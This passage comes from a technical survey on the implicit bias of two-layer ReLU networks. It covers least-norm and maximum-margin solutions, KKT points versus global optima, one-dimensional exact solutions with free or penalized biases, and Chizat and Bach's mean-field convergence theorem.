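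*Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) uses the same regions to turn training into a finite convex problem. The unknowns are two weight vectors for each activation pattern, one for a positive neuron and one for a negative neuron, and the penalty is the sum of the vectors' lengths. If the network is wide enough, the solutions of this problem give all the globally optimal networks, up to reordering neurons and splitting them into copies. The difficulty is that the number of patterns grows rapidly with the input dimension.

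The result depends on the penalty. If the biases are not penalized, merging two neurons with the same input weights and different biases does not reduce the penalty. De Dios and Bruna note that their theorems then fail, and for one-dimensional data there can be infinitely many solutions, with any number of kinks. They do extend the theorems to the penalty that noise in the training labels induces in SGD, at least for neurons that are active on enough of the data. Adding noise to the weights instead spreads out the distribution of neurons, so the minimizers have a smooth density over directions rather than finitely many neurons.

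### From fitting targets to maximizing the margin

The results for exact targets also hold for maximum-margin classifiers, which only have to satisfy yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1. A maximum-margin solution f is a least-norm fit to its own outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), because any function with the same outputs also satisfies the margin constraints and so cannot have a smaller norm. Every maximum-margin solution therefore has finitely many neurons, and at least one has at most n. De Dios and Bruna use this argument for weight decay, and it works for any loss that depends only on the network's outputs at the training points.

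In the classification problem, pᵢ is the multiplier λᵢ from the KKT conditions times the label yᵢ. Only support vectors can have non-zero multipliers, so only they create regions and limit the number of neurons.

### Comparing the two bounds

The earlier formula for the number of activation patterns also gives the number of regions. For ten points in general position in the plane, each neuron has d = 3 weights, including the bias, so there are 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 regions.

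| Training points | Input dimension | Some least-norm solution has at most | Every least-norm solution has at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 neurons | 20 neurons |
| 10 | 2 | 10 neurons | 92 neurons |
| 100 | 2 | 100 neurons | 9,902 neurons |
| 100 | 10 | 100 neurons | 3.5 × 10¹³ neurons |

If only four of the ten points in the plane are support vectors, the bound on every maximum-margin solution falls from 92 to 14.

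Neither bound guarantees a small number of neurons. With a training set of 60,000 images, even the smaller bound permits 60,000 neurons, more than most hidden layers contain. The larger bound is no tighter than the limit that the KKT conditions already placed on trained networks. The least-norm results add that all solutions share one list of directions, and that pruning can always reduce a solution to at most n neurons. Getting far below n requires structure in the data, as in the two-point example with equal labels.

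In Del Grande and colleagues' numerical experiment, the number of neurons stayed well below their bound. They fitted five points in the plane with a network without biases, starting from 100,000 neurons and optimizing the penalized objective with Adam. Every 200 steps they deleted the neurons with coefficients below 0.01, which itself helped to reduce the number. Three neurons remained, and η reached ±1 exactly at their directions. Two of the three were at the threshold of a training point. When they varied the penalty between 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁷, smaller penalties gave more neurons, but always fewer than the ten that the regions allow.

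### What separates a KKT point from a global optimum

We can now state the difference between the networks that gradient flow is guaranteed to approach and the networks of least norm. Define η with pᵢ = λᵢyᵢ, where the λᵢ are the multipliers of a KKT point. The KKT equation for an output weight becomes

aⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ η(vⱼ)

Since |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖ at a KKT point, η must be 1 at every positive neuron and −1 at every negative one. The equation for the input weights also makes η stationary with respect to direction at each neuron. The KKT conditions do not restrict η at directions where the network has no neuron. A KKT point is a global optimum if and only if |η(v)| ≤ 1 at every direction v.

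The objective value at a KKT point is also at most M times the minimum, where M is the largest value of |η|. The objective value at a KKT point equals the sum of its multipliers. Dividing all the multipliers by M brings η back into the range from −1 to 1, so the lower bound from the previous argument applies, and the minimum is at least the KKT point's objective value divided by M.

| KKT point | Neurons | M | Cost | Cost divided by M | Least cost |
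|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, two-point example | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Network B, two-point example | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| One upward neuron, inputs (±1, ¼) | 1 | 2.06 | 4 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Six neurons, four perpendicular inputs | 6 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |

The lower bound is exact in all four cases because the examples are so symmetric, but it need not be exact in general. Finding M requires finding the direction with the largest |η|, which Bach showed to be NP-hard in general. Sampling a direction with |η| > 1 proves that a network is not optimal, but failing to find one does not prove that it is optimal.

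The certificate also determines how fast neurons grow late in training. A small neuron with direction v, whose output weight has the same sign as η(v), grows at a relative rate proportional to |η(v)|, while the neurons of the KKT point grow at the rate for |η| = 1. At network B, η is 1.41 along (1, 1), so the third neuron in the earlier example grew √2 times as fast as the first two and eventually dominated. Gradient flow stays at B only if no neuron has a positive output weight where η > 1 or a negative output weight where η < −1.

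### Uniqueness and noise

A finite solution need not be unique. For the four inputs (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), η reaches 1 at all four diagonal directions, and any split of the weight between the two pairs of neurons has the same norm. Del Grande and colleagues show that a solution is unique if |η| is less than 1 everywhere except at the solution's neurons and the vectors φ(vⱼ) are linearly independent. In the four-input example, the four-neuron solution violates the second condition and the two-neuron solutions violate the first. In low dimensions we can check the first condition directly, because each region or piece of a boundary has only one candidate for a peak.

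They also proved that the number of neurons can stay the same when the targets contain errors and training uses weight decay. Their theorem assumes a least-norm solution with N neurons that meets the uniqueness conditions, plus a further condition on any neuron that lies at a data point's threshold. If λ is small enough and the size of the errors is at most a fixed multiple of λ, every solution of the penalized problem has exactly N neurons, and the neurons' directions and coefficients approach the original ones as λ goes to zero. When no neuron lies at a threshold, the difference from the original values is proportional to λ, under a rank condition that requires at least N·d training points, where d is the number of weights per neuron.

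A variant of the two-point example shows why the errors must be small relative to λ. Let the targets be 1 and 0, so that one neuron along (1, 0) fits them, and suppose an error changes the second target to −0.05. With λ = 0.1, the optimal network still has one neuron, with coefficient 0.9. With λ = 0.01, it has a second neuron, along (0, 1) with coefficient −0.04, that fits only the error. When the data are noisy, training with very weak weight decay is therefore not a reliable way to find the number of neurons in the underlying function.

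### Least norm and fewest neurons

The norm measures total weight, so a network with fewer neurons can have a larger norm. For the inputs (±1, ¼), the single upward neuron needs a total weight of 4, while two neurons, one along each input, need only 1.94. The certificate shows that the two-neuron network is the unique least-norm solution, even though one neuron is enough to fit the data.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in networks with a skip connection, an extra linear unit with the same weight decay as the neurons. They drew n random Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and labelled them with a linear function, which the skip connection can represent on its own. If n > 2d, the least-norm network recovers the function with high probability and all its ReLU neurons are zero, whatever its width. If n < 2d, it fails to recover the function with high probability. For example, with 100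 input dimensions and 150 examples, ordinary linear regression recovers the function but the least-norm network does not, because using ReLU neurons lets it fit the data with a smaller weight norm.

De Dios and Bruna describe the problem as a choice between two objectives. Once we know the directions that the least-norm solutions share, we can find their coefficients by minimizing the sum of absolute values under n linear constraints. To find the fewest neurons, we would instead minimize the number of non-zero coefficients. Researchers in compressed sensing study when these two problems have the same answer, but De Dios and Bruna leave that question open for neural networks.

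Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, instead replace each |c| in the penalty with |c|^p, where p is between 0 and 1. This makes the penalty smaller when weight is concentrated in one neuron than when the same weight is divided among several. With p = ½, one coefficient of 2 adds 1.41 to the penalty, while two coefficients of 1 add 2. As p goes to zero, each active neuron's contribution approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the number of active neurons.

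For one-dimensional inputs, with free biases and a free linear term, the quantity to minimize is the sum of |slope change|^p over the kinks. One example is the data set (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), whose points lie on a curve that bends upward.

| Fit | Kinks at | Each slope change | Cost at p = 1 | Cost at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between neighbours | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
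| Four small bends | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |
| One sharp bend | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

These fits have the same ordinary norm, but the one with a single neuron has the smallest penalty at p = ½. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for any p below 1, a minimizer of the penalty on N data points has at most N − 2 neurons and also minimizes the ordinary norm. When p is below a threshold p* that depends on the data, the minimizer has the fewest neurons possible. If the data never bend in the same direction at more than two consecutive points, as here, this is true for every p below 1. The proof describes the candidate functions by a set of slopes, each of which can vary between two limits. The penalty is concave in these slopes, so its minimum is at one of the set's finitely many corners.

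With several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak's penalty applies to each input weight and bias separately, and when p is below the threshold, minimizing it minimizes the number of non-zero weights and biases, not the number of neurons. In the two-point example without biases, network A has one neuron with two non-zero input weights, and network B has two neurons with one each. The penalty is 2 for both networks for every p, so it does not favour the one with fewer neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak also show that every minimizer of their penalty has at most N neurons, while with the ordinary norm this is guaranteed only for some minimizers.

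There is no known efficient way to compute the threshold p*. The objective with p < 1 is also non-convex even over weight distributions, so we can no longer use the certificate to test for global optimality. In Nakhleh and Nowak's experiments on synthetic data, an algorithm designed for these penalties, with p = 0.4, found the sparsest fit to a one-dimensional dataset. It also produced much sparser networks, much earlier in training, than Adam without a penalty or with weight decay. Even with p = 1, their algorithm gave sparser networks than weight decay, although in one dimension the two penalties have the same minimizers if biases are free. Much of that difference therefore probably comes from the training algorithms rather than the objectives.

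## Exact solutions for one-dimensional inputs

With one-dimensional inputs, a two-layer ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and we can calculate its norm from its graph. This makes the least-norm problem simple enough to solve completely. The solutions show when a least-norm function is unique and when it has the fewest possible kinks. In classification, we can also compare trained networks with the exact minimum.

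### Regression with free biases

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes every least-norm fit to a set of regression targets when the norm leaves out the biases. Its networks also have an unpenalized linear skip connection, a₀x + b₀.

Least-norm fits can be described using the function that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At each data point, this function bends upward, downward or not at all. A least-norm fit must follow the straight line between two neighbouring points where the straight-line function bends in opposite directions, next to a point with no bend, and at both ends of the data. Across a run of points where the straight-line function bends upward, the fit can be any function that passes through the points and never bends downward, including at the ends of the run. For a run of downward bends, the directions are reversed.

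In the earlier example with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the bends at x = 1 and x = 2 are both upward. Every least-norm fit is therefore 0 up to x = 1 and 2x − 3 from x = 2 onward, but at x = 1.5 it can take any value from 0 to 0.5. A single bend at x = 1.5 gives 0, and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.5. All these fits have the same norm, however many kinks they have.

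The extra kinks do little harm to accuracy. Hanin considers m evenly spaced data points on [0, 1] from a target whose slope never exceeds L. Every least-norm fit is then within 2L/m of the target everywhere, and no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. With L = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02 whether the fit has fifty kinks or thousands, so a small norm can guarantee an accurate fit even when the fit uses many neurons.

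### Regression with penalized biases

In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion keep the free skip connection but include the hidden biases in the norm. A slope change of c at position t then adds |c|√(1 + t²) to the penalty, which is the length of the vector (c, −ct). Two upward kinks with no data point between them can therefore merge, like neurons with the same activation pattern, into one kink whose vector is the sum of theirs, which lowers the penalty.

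| Fit to the four points | Biases free | Biases penalized |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp bend at 1.5 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Four small bends between 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.614 |
| Straight lines, bends at 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.650 |

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the least-norm fit is unique for any regression data and has at most one kink in each gap between neighbouring points. Their proof reduces the problem to choosing the function's slope as it reaches each data point. Two consecutive slopes determine the position and size of the kink between the points, and only one sequence of slopes gives the smallest norm.

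The least-norm fit does not always have the fewest kinks. A run of m upward bends requires at least m/2 kinks, rounded up, since one kink can replace two neighbouring bends. Boursier and Flammarion showed that the least-norm fit has the fewest possible kinks if no more than three bends in a row go the same way. Data from a smooth curve such as a parabola usually violate this condition, because all the bends are in the same direction.

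A run of four bends is enough for the least-norm fit to be able to use more kinks than necessary. One example is the six points (±0.5, 0), (±1.5, 0.5) and (±2.5, 1.5). Two kinks at ±1, each with a slope change of 1, fit all six with a penalty of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The least-norm fit has a penalty of 2.8 and uses three kinks, one at 0 with a slope change of 0.8 and two at ±4/3 with a slope change of 0.6 each. A slope change adds least to the penalty at the origin, so moving some of the bending there lowers the total even though it takes an extra kink.

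Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons, weight decay of 10⁻³ and no skip connection. When weight decay applied to the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When it did not, the kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth in one place and had a clear extra kink at 0. With small initial weights, both versions gave sparse functions. They attribute this to the implicit bias of training, which affects the biases whether or not weight decay does.

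### The least-norm classifiers

For classification, Drabik and colleagues sort the inputs and look for label switches, the places where two neighbouring inputs have different labels. The r switches divide the data into r + 1 segments, each with a single label, and r − 1 of these have a neighbour on both sides. The main theorem assumes at least three switches, and that the first two segments lie to the left of the origin and the last two to the right. The assumption about the origin matters only when the norm includes the biases.

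With free biases, the least-norm classifiers are exactly the piecewise linear functions that meet two conditions:

- at every label switch, the function equals the label, +1 or −1, at both of the neighbouring inputs;
- every kink lies in one of the r − 1 inner segments and bends upward if the segment's label is −1 and downward if it is +1.

When the biases are penalized, the least-norm classifier is the only one of these functions with exactly one kink in each inner segment, or r − 1 kinks in total. No classifier can have fewer, because the function must cross zero at every switch, alternately rising and falling, and each change of direction requires a kink.

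Suppose the inputs −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2 have labels +, −, −, + and −. The label switches three times, and the function must cross these switches with slopes −2, 1 and −2. The input 1 is the only one labeled + between two switches, so the slope must fall by 3 exactly there. The inputs −2 and −1 are both labeled −, and the slope must rise by 3 over the interval from −2 to −1. The function can do this with one kink at −5/3, where the lines from the two sides meet, or with kinks at both −2 and −1 and a constant value of −1 between them.

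| Kinks in the negative segment | Slope changes | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalized biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 3 | 3 | √34 ≈ 5.83 |
| −2 and −1 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2√5 + √2 ≈ 5.89 |

The triangle inequality explains the last column. The two kinks have vectors (2, 4) and (1, 1), and their sum, (3, 5), has length √34, less than the sum of their separate lengths. The kink at 1 adds the same amount to the cost of both functions, 3 with free biases and 4.24 with penalized biases.

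The preference for the sparser function is weak. With biases included, the total penalty is 10.07 for the sparser function and 10.13 for the other, a difference of about half a percent. The preference also depends on the data lying near the origin. If we add 100 to every input, the penalty for the bends in the negative segment differs between the two functions by only about one part in a billion. The single kink still has the smaller penalty, but the difference would hardly affect a training run.

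The predicted class also changes at different points from the kinks. The sparser function crosses zero at −2.5, 0 and 1.5, while its kinks are at −5/3 and 1. Each kink is the point where the lines through two neighbouring switches meet, so its position depends only on the inputs at those switches. Adding a thousand more negative examples between −2 and −1 would leave the function unchanged. Drabik and colleagues note that this matters for privacy, because anyone who has a least-norm classifier can recover the inputs on both sides of every switch. Those inputs are the points where the graph reaches +1 or −1 without staying there.

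Boursier and Flammarion showed that, with an unpenalized skip connection and penalized biases, the least-norm classifiers have the fewest possible kinks. They conjectured that there is only one such classifier. Drabik and colleagues proved the conjecture and showed that the same function is optimal without the skip connection.

### One kink can take two neurons

The number of kinks is not the effective width, since a right-facing neuron (x − t)₊ and a left-facing neuron (t − x)₊ can share a kink. In the five-point example, a network without a skip connection can attain the cost of 10.07 in only one way, apart from splitting neurons into copies:

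| Kink | Direction | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | right-facing | 0.375 |
| −5/3 | left-facing | 2.625 |
| 1 | right-facing | −2.375 |
| 1 | left-facing | −0.625 |

The two coefficients at each kink add up to the required slope change, 3 or −3, and the split between them determines the slopes at the two ends and the height of the graph. The network therefore has an effective width of four, although the function has only two kinks. With a free skip connection, two neurons are enough, because the linear term can supply the slope and height.

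Counting kinks can also miss neurons altogether, as in (x)₊ − (−x)₊, which equals x and has no kinks.

### Why KKT points can be suboptimal, and what a skip connection changes

The direction a neuron faces can also trap training. Drabik and colleagues consider the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +, −, + and −, free biases and no skip connection. The least-norm function has slopes −2, 1 and −2, with kinks at −1 and 1, and an objective value of 6. They also found plateaus of KKT points with objective values of 11 and 7 in networks with four neurons.

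These costs depend on which way the neurons at the two kinks face. If the neuron at −1 faces right and the one at 1 faces left, with coefficients 3 and −3, the slope changes are right, but the slopes themselves are 3, 6 and 3, which is too steep by 5 everywhere. Two more neurons, with kinks beyond the data on either side, correct the slope. Both are active on all four inputs, so they act as a linear term on the data, and they add 5 to the cost, for a total of 11. If the neurons at the kinks instead face away from each other, the slopes are −3, 0 and −3, the correction is only 1 and the total cost is 7. At the optimum, each kink has neurons facing both ways and the network needs no correction.

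These KKT points form plateaus because moving the two outer kinks further out changes neither the function on the data nor the cost. The optimum requires neurons that face the other way at the existing kinks, and small changes to the four neurons do not produce any. Drabik and colleagues also report, without writing out the proof, that the networks with cost 11 are local minima.

Penalizing the biases does not remove such points. The paper's second example has inputs −10, −6, −5, −4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, with labels −, +, −, +, +, −, + and −. Between −4 and 4, the least-norm classifier has one kink, at 0, with a slope change of −4 and a penalty of 4. A KKT point instead has two kinks, at −0.5 and 0.5, with a total penalty of 4.47. The neuron at −0.5 faces right and the one at 0.5 faces left, so their activation patterns are opposite and the merging argument does not apply. The network at this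 KKT point has six kinks in total, though five would be enough.

With a free skip connection, these traps disappear. Since (x − t)₊ − (t − x)₊ = x − t, reversing a neuron's direction changes the function only by a linear term, which the skip connection can absorb without increasing the norm. Drabik and colleagues proved that every KKT point is then a global optimum, whatever the network's width and whether or not the norm includes the biases. Their proof shows that if a network's function violates the conditions of the theorem, a small change to the network lowers its norm while preserving all the margins, so the network cannot be a KKT point.

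This result does not show that gradient flow finds the optimum, because a skip connection breaks the homogeneity that Lyu and Li's theorem requires.

### What gradient flow guarantees without a skip connection

For homogeneous networks with one-dimensional inputs, the KKT conditions still limit the number of linear pieces. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, assume that a network with r neurons labels the data, so the label changes at most r times along the line. They prove that once the loss is low enough for Lyu and Li's theorem to apply, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, whatever the initial weights and width.

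For three label switches, this bound is 163 pieces, and it does not grow with the data, whereas the earlier argument about activation patterns allows two neuron directions for each training input, or 2,000 directions for 1,000 inputs. However, a bound on the number of pieces does not by itself limit the number of neuron directions, because opposite-facing neurons can cancel each other's kinks.

Safran and colleagues also proved that training reaches the required loss with high probability, but only for very wide networks with large initial hidden weights and small output weights. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the labels change three times, with changes at least 0.1 apart, their proof requires about 450,000 neurons for a 90% chance of success, regardless of the size of the training set. They also gave a target for which a width below 1.3r is not enough to learn the labels well under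 the same kind of initialization. Training may therefore need more neurons than the final function has pieces.

Drabik and colleagues reduce the bound from 32r + 67 pieces to r, but only for networks with a free skip connection or for global optima rather than all KKT points. Neither condition holds for the networks that Lyu and Li's theorem covers. The eight-point example shows that r is too low for those networks, since its KKT point has seven pieces and the data have six switches. The bound of Safran and colleagues allows 259 pieces for six switches, so the true maximum for KKT points in that case is between 7 and 259.

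### Weight decay and the logistic loss

Drabik and colleagues also studied the logistic loss with weight decay. When λ is small, the minimizer is close to a least-norm classifier but more restricted. For the average logistic loss, λ is small enough if it is at most

d / (24 (r − 1) n log n)

where d is the smallest gap between inputs at a label switch and n is the number of inputs. For the five-point example, this is 0.0026. With penalized biases, the limit is lower, 0.0008, because it also depends on how far the inputs are from the origin.

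With penalized biases, the minimizer is again unique and has r − 1 kinks. With free biases, there can still be many minimizers, but all the kinks in a segment must now lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. Suppose we add a negative example at −1.5 to the five points. The function with kinks at −2 and −1 still has the least norm, and its value at −1.5 is −1. We can lower that value without increasing the norm. This makes no difference under the constraint yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1, which is already met, but it reduces the logistic loss because the example's margin grows. For small λ, all the kinks in this segment must therefore lie between −2 and −1.5, the gap that contains −5/3.

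The minimizer may have more than one kink in that gap. In the limit of small λ, for example, the slope can rise by 1 at −2 and by 2 at −1.5. But as the data become denser, the gap shrinks and the kinks move closer together. Most least-norm classifiers with free biases are thus not limits of weight-decay solutions as λ goes to zero. Being such a limit restricts where the kinks may lie, but not how many there are.

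A free skip connection also makes any stationary point of the penalized loss a global minimum, provided the network classifies every training point correctly. This result applies more directly to ordinary training with weight decay than the one about KKT points, because it doesn't require homogeneity or infinite training time.

Drabik and colleagues tested these predictions in 6,000 training runs. They drew between 4 and 12 class boundaries at random on the interval (−1, 1) and used them to label between 4 and 36 inputs. The networks had one to five times as many neurons as there were boundaries, up to 60. Each run used 20 million steps of Adam on the full dataset, with 60 random seeds for each combination of settings. Since the theory reduces the problem to a small convex one, they could compute the true minimum of the loss for each run and measure how far above it the final loss was.

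With a skip connection, training consistently reached the minimum or came close. Without one, the best runs reached it, but the average and worst runs usually ended well above it. Networks with penalized biases ended at or near r − 1 kinks, especially if they had a skip connection, while those with free biases typically had more, especially if they lacked one. Only networks of the smallest width often failed to classify all the training points.

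When counting kinks, Drabik and colleagues grouped those closer together than 2% of the smallest gap between neighboring inputs with different labels, and ignored any group whose total slope change was below 0.01. To make a positive margin easy to reach, they started training with large hidden weights, small output weights and kinks spread evenly over the gaps between inputs.

The experiments all used weight decay, so they do not test the implicit bias of gradient flow. It is still an open question which KKT points gradient flow selects without weight decay or a skip connection. Drabik and colleagues suggest comparing the limit of gradient flow with their exact solution, but they warn that the direction of the weights can converge extremely slowly.

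## Infinitely wide networks trained on the logistic loss

Gradient flow on a finite network converges in direction to a KKT point, which can be as poor as network B. In 2020, Chizat and Bach showed that infinitely wide networks avoid poor KKT points under certain assumptions. If training without weight decay converges in a suitable sense, the limit has the largest possible margin for its variation norm, which is the least total weight needed to represent the function.

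### Neurons as particles

To let the width m go to infinity, we have to keep the output finite. Mean-field theory therefore averages the neurons instead of summing them,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x)₊

and multiplies the learning rate by m, so that each neuron moves at a speed that does not shrink as the network widens. The other neurons affect a neuron's motion only through the network's outputs on the training data. We can therefore picture each neuron as a particle moving through the space of weights. As m grows, the cloud of particles approaches a continuous distribution, and training moves this distribution along what mathematicians call a Wasserstein gradient flow. The scaling matters. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, contrast it with another common choice, the neural tangent kernel scaling, under which the neurons barely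 leave their starting positions and training reduces to a kernel method.

Chizat and Bach follow the negative logarithm of the average loss, which gives the same path as the loss itself at a different speed. Let qᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ). For the exponential loss, training point i then pulls on the neurons with strength

pᵢ = exp(−qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−qₖ)

These strengths add up to 1. For a neuron direction v, let

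J(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢ (v·xᵢ)₊

If a neuron has direction v and a positive output weight a equal to ‖w‖, its weights grow at the relative rate J(v) and its direction turns toward larger values of J. Both effects are reversed for a neuron with a negative output weight. J is the dual certificate up to scale, except that it changes during training. Late in training, the pᵢ are concentrated on the points with the smallest margin, so the fastest-growing neurons are those whose directions raise the outputs on these points.

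In the two-point example, p is (½, ½) whenever the outputs on the two points are equal. Then J is 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two directions of network B, and 0.71 at (0.71, 0.71), the direction of network A. The ratio of these values is √2, the factor by which the third neuron outgrew the other two in the earlier run. Two neurons can miss the faster direction, but a wide network almost certainly has a neuron that starts in the positive quadrant with a positive output weight. Each random neuron has a one in eight chance of starting this way, so the chance that a network has none is 26% for ten neurons and 0.13% for fifty. Even then, as the earlier run showed, the faster neuron takes longer to dominate than any realistic training run lasts.

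### The theorem

The mechanism was already at work in an earlier theorem. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if the initial neurons are diverse enough, the loss is convex and the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. On separable data with the logistic loss the weights diverge, so there is no limit to which that theorem could apply. The 2020 theorem looks instead at the normalized distribution, which records what share of the squared norm lies in each direction. It assumes that:

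- each neuron's contribution to the output is homogeneous of order 2 in its weights, and for every neuron there is another that computes its negative;
- the loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic and exponential losses;
- on each training input, a neuron's contribution is differentiable in its weights with a Lipschitz gradient, and satisfies a technical condition called subanalyticity;
- infinitely wide networks of this kind can fit any labels on the training inputs;
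- the initial distribution puts some weight near every direction.

If the strengths pᵢ and the normalized distribution both converge, the limiting distribution maximizes the margin among all distributions of total weight 1.

The condition on the initial distribution is essential. If all the neurons start out identical, they get identical gradients and stay identical, so the network only ever has one direction. A linear predictor, by contrast, reaches the maximum margin from any starting point.

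A corollary for finite networks is that the margin tends to the maximum, γ₁, as the width and the training time both go to infinity, in either order. The order doesn't matter because the smoothed margin can hardly fall once the weights are large, so a sufficiently wide network that gets close to γ₁ stays close.

A margin close to γ₁ only loosely restricts where the weight can lie. Let p be the optimal strengths, for which the peak of J is γ₁. The smallest margin is at most Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, which is the average of J over the network's weight, with a minus sign for negative neurons. If the margin is within 1% of γ₁, at most 10% of the weight can lie where J is below 90% of its peak. In the two-point example, at least 90% of the weight must then lie within 26° of (0.71, 0.71). Many distinct neurons fit in that range, so a network can have both a nearly maximal margin and a large effective width.

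### Why the limit is optimal

The proof shows that fast-growing directions come to dominate. Let J∞ be the limit of J, defined on the directions of a neuron's weights, including the output weight, and let M be the largest value of J∞. M is positive because J∞ is not zero everywhere and every neuron has a counterpart with the opposite sign.

Late in training, no neuron leaves the set of directions where J∞ is at least some level slightly below M, because neurons turn toward larger values of J. This requires the slope of J∞ to be nonzero everywhere on the set's boundary, and the subanalyticity condition guarantees that we can choose such a level. The set contained some weight at the start, and because the flow is smooth, it still does at any later time. Once neurons stop leaving the set, its weight grows exponentially, at a rate close to the highest possible.

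The total weight therefore grows without bound, which drives the loss to zero, so in the limit only the points with the smallest margin have non-zero strength pᵢ. Weight in directions where J∞ is clearly below M grows more slowly, so its share of the total goes to zero, and in the limit all the weight lies where J∞ = M.

These two properties imply optimality, by the same argument that showed a dual certificate proves least norm. A KKT point can violate the certificate's conditions in directions where it has no neurons, but an initial distribution that covers every direction rules this out.

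### Convergence, speed and width

Chizat and Bach assume that the strengths and the normalized distribution converge, and list proving this as an open question. Because the shares add up to 1, the distribution always has limit points, and the missing step is to prove that there is only one. For finite networks, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction of the weights converges, but their argument works with finitely many parameters and leads only to a KKT point.

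Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, weakened the corresponding assumption in the 2018 theorem. He showed that the training risk reaches its minimum if and only if a function closely related to J converges to a unique limit, whether or not the neurons themselves converge. But his main setting excludes separable data, because it requires the expected loss at almost every input to go to infinity as the output goes to either plus or minus infinity. With the logistic loss, both labels must therefore occur at almost every input.

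Petit and colleagues extended the 2018 theorem to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer. They also assume that the flow converges, but without normalization, so their result does not cover a network whose weights diverge on separable data.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate or sufficient width. Bach and Chizat note that the available estimates of the number of neurons needed to approximate the infinite network grow exponentially with training time, so they are useless for long runs.

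The required width can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, with n perpendicular inputs of equal length, all labeled +1, and ReLU neurons without biases, the only maximum-margin network uses a single neuron direction, along the sum of the inputs. As we saw, a neuron that starts inactive on one of these inputs stays inactive on it, so only neurons that start active on all n inputs, on average one in 2ⁿ, can reach that direction.

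| Perpendicular inputs | Share of neurons that start on for all of them | Chance that 1,000 neurons include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | practically 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

With twenty inputs, a network of 1,000 neurons therefore almost never reaches the maximum margin, however long we train it. It may still come close to it with neurons that respond to most of the inputs.

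Less extreme problems need far fewer neurons. Bach and Chizat trained networks to predict the outputs of a "teacher" network with four hidden neurons and two-dimensional inputs. With 100 or 1,000 neurons, all the trained neurons converged to the teacher's directions. With 20, the network also found the global optimum, which they could not explain, and with five it could fail. In a second test, they used 100 input dimensions and a teacher with ten neurons, and counted a run as successful if its final risk was below 10⁻³. Over 30 repetitions, the success rate rose quickly toward 100% as the width increased beyond ten. Both tests used the squared loss and unlimited fresh data, so they are evidence about the particle picture but not about margins.

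Chizat and Bach obtained a rate for a simplified version of training, in which each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its size changes. After t steps with a suitable step size, the best margin so far is within about log(t)/√t of the largest margin available with those directions, up to constants. This bound depends only logarithmically on the width. But the initial directions must then already be good, and in high dimensions it can take exponentially many fixed directions to match what a few movable neurons can do.

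### The gap between ReLU and squared ReLU

Chizat and Bach's main theorem covers squared ReLU neurons, ±(w·x)₊², which have a fixed sign and no separate output weight. It does not cover ordinary ReLU neurons, because their contribution is not differentiable at the threshold, although Chizat and Bach summarize their work as a result about ReLU networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes the theorem as one about smooth networks.

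The proof that every least-norm ReLU solution has finitely many neurons relies on the certificate being linear on each region of directions, so that it can peak at most once there. With squared ReLU neurons, the certificate is quadratic on each region and can have the same value along a whole arc, so the proof does not carry over.

The two-point example with p = (½, ½) shows the difference. The squared ReLU version of J is ½(v₁)₊² + ½(v₂)₊². On the unit circle, v₁² + v₂² = 1, so J equals its maximum, ½, at every direction in the positive quadrant. Networks A and B, rebuilt with squared ReLU neurons, both have the maximum margin.

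We can solve the training dynamics exactly when the initial directions are spread evenly over the circle and half of the neurons have a positive sign and half a negative one. By symmetry, p stays at (½, ½). Every positive coordinate of a positive neuron's weights then grows like eᵗ, and every negative coordinate stays constant. Positive neurons in the positive quadrant therefore grow without turning, and those with one positive and one negative coordinate turn toward (1, 0) or (0, 1). The negative neurons' share of the weight shrinks.

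| | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| J at (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| J at (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Largest margin with total weight 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Limit of training from an even start | all the weight on (0.71, 0.71) | half the weight spread over the quarter circle, a quarter on (1, 0) and a quarter on (0, 1) |

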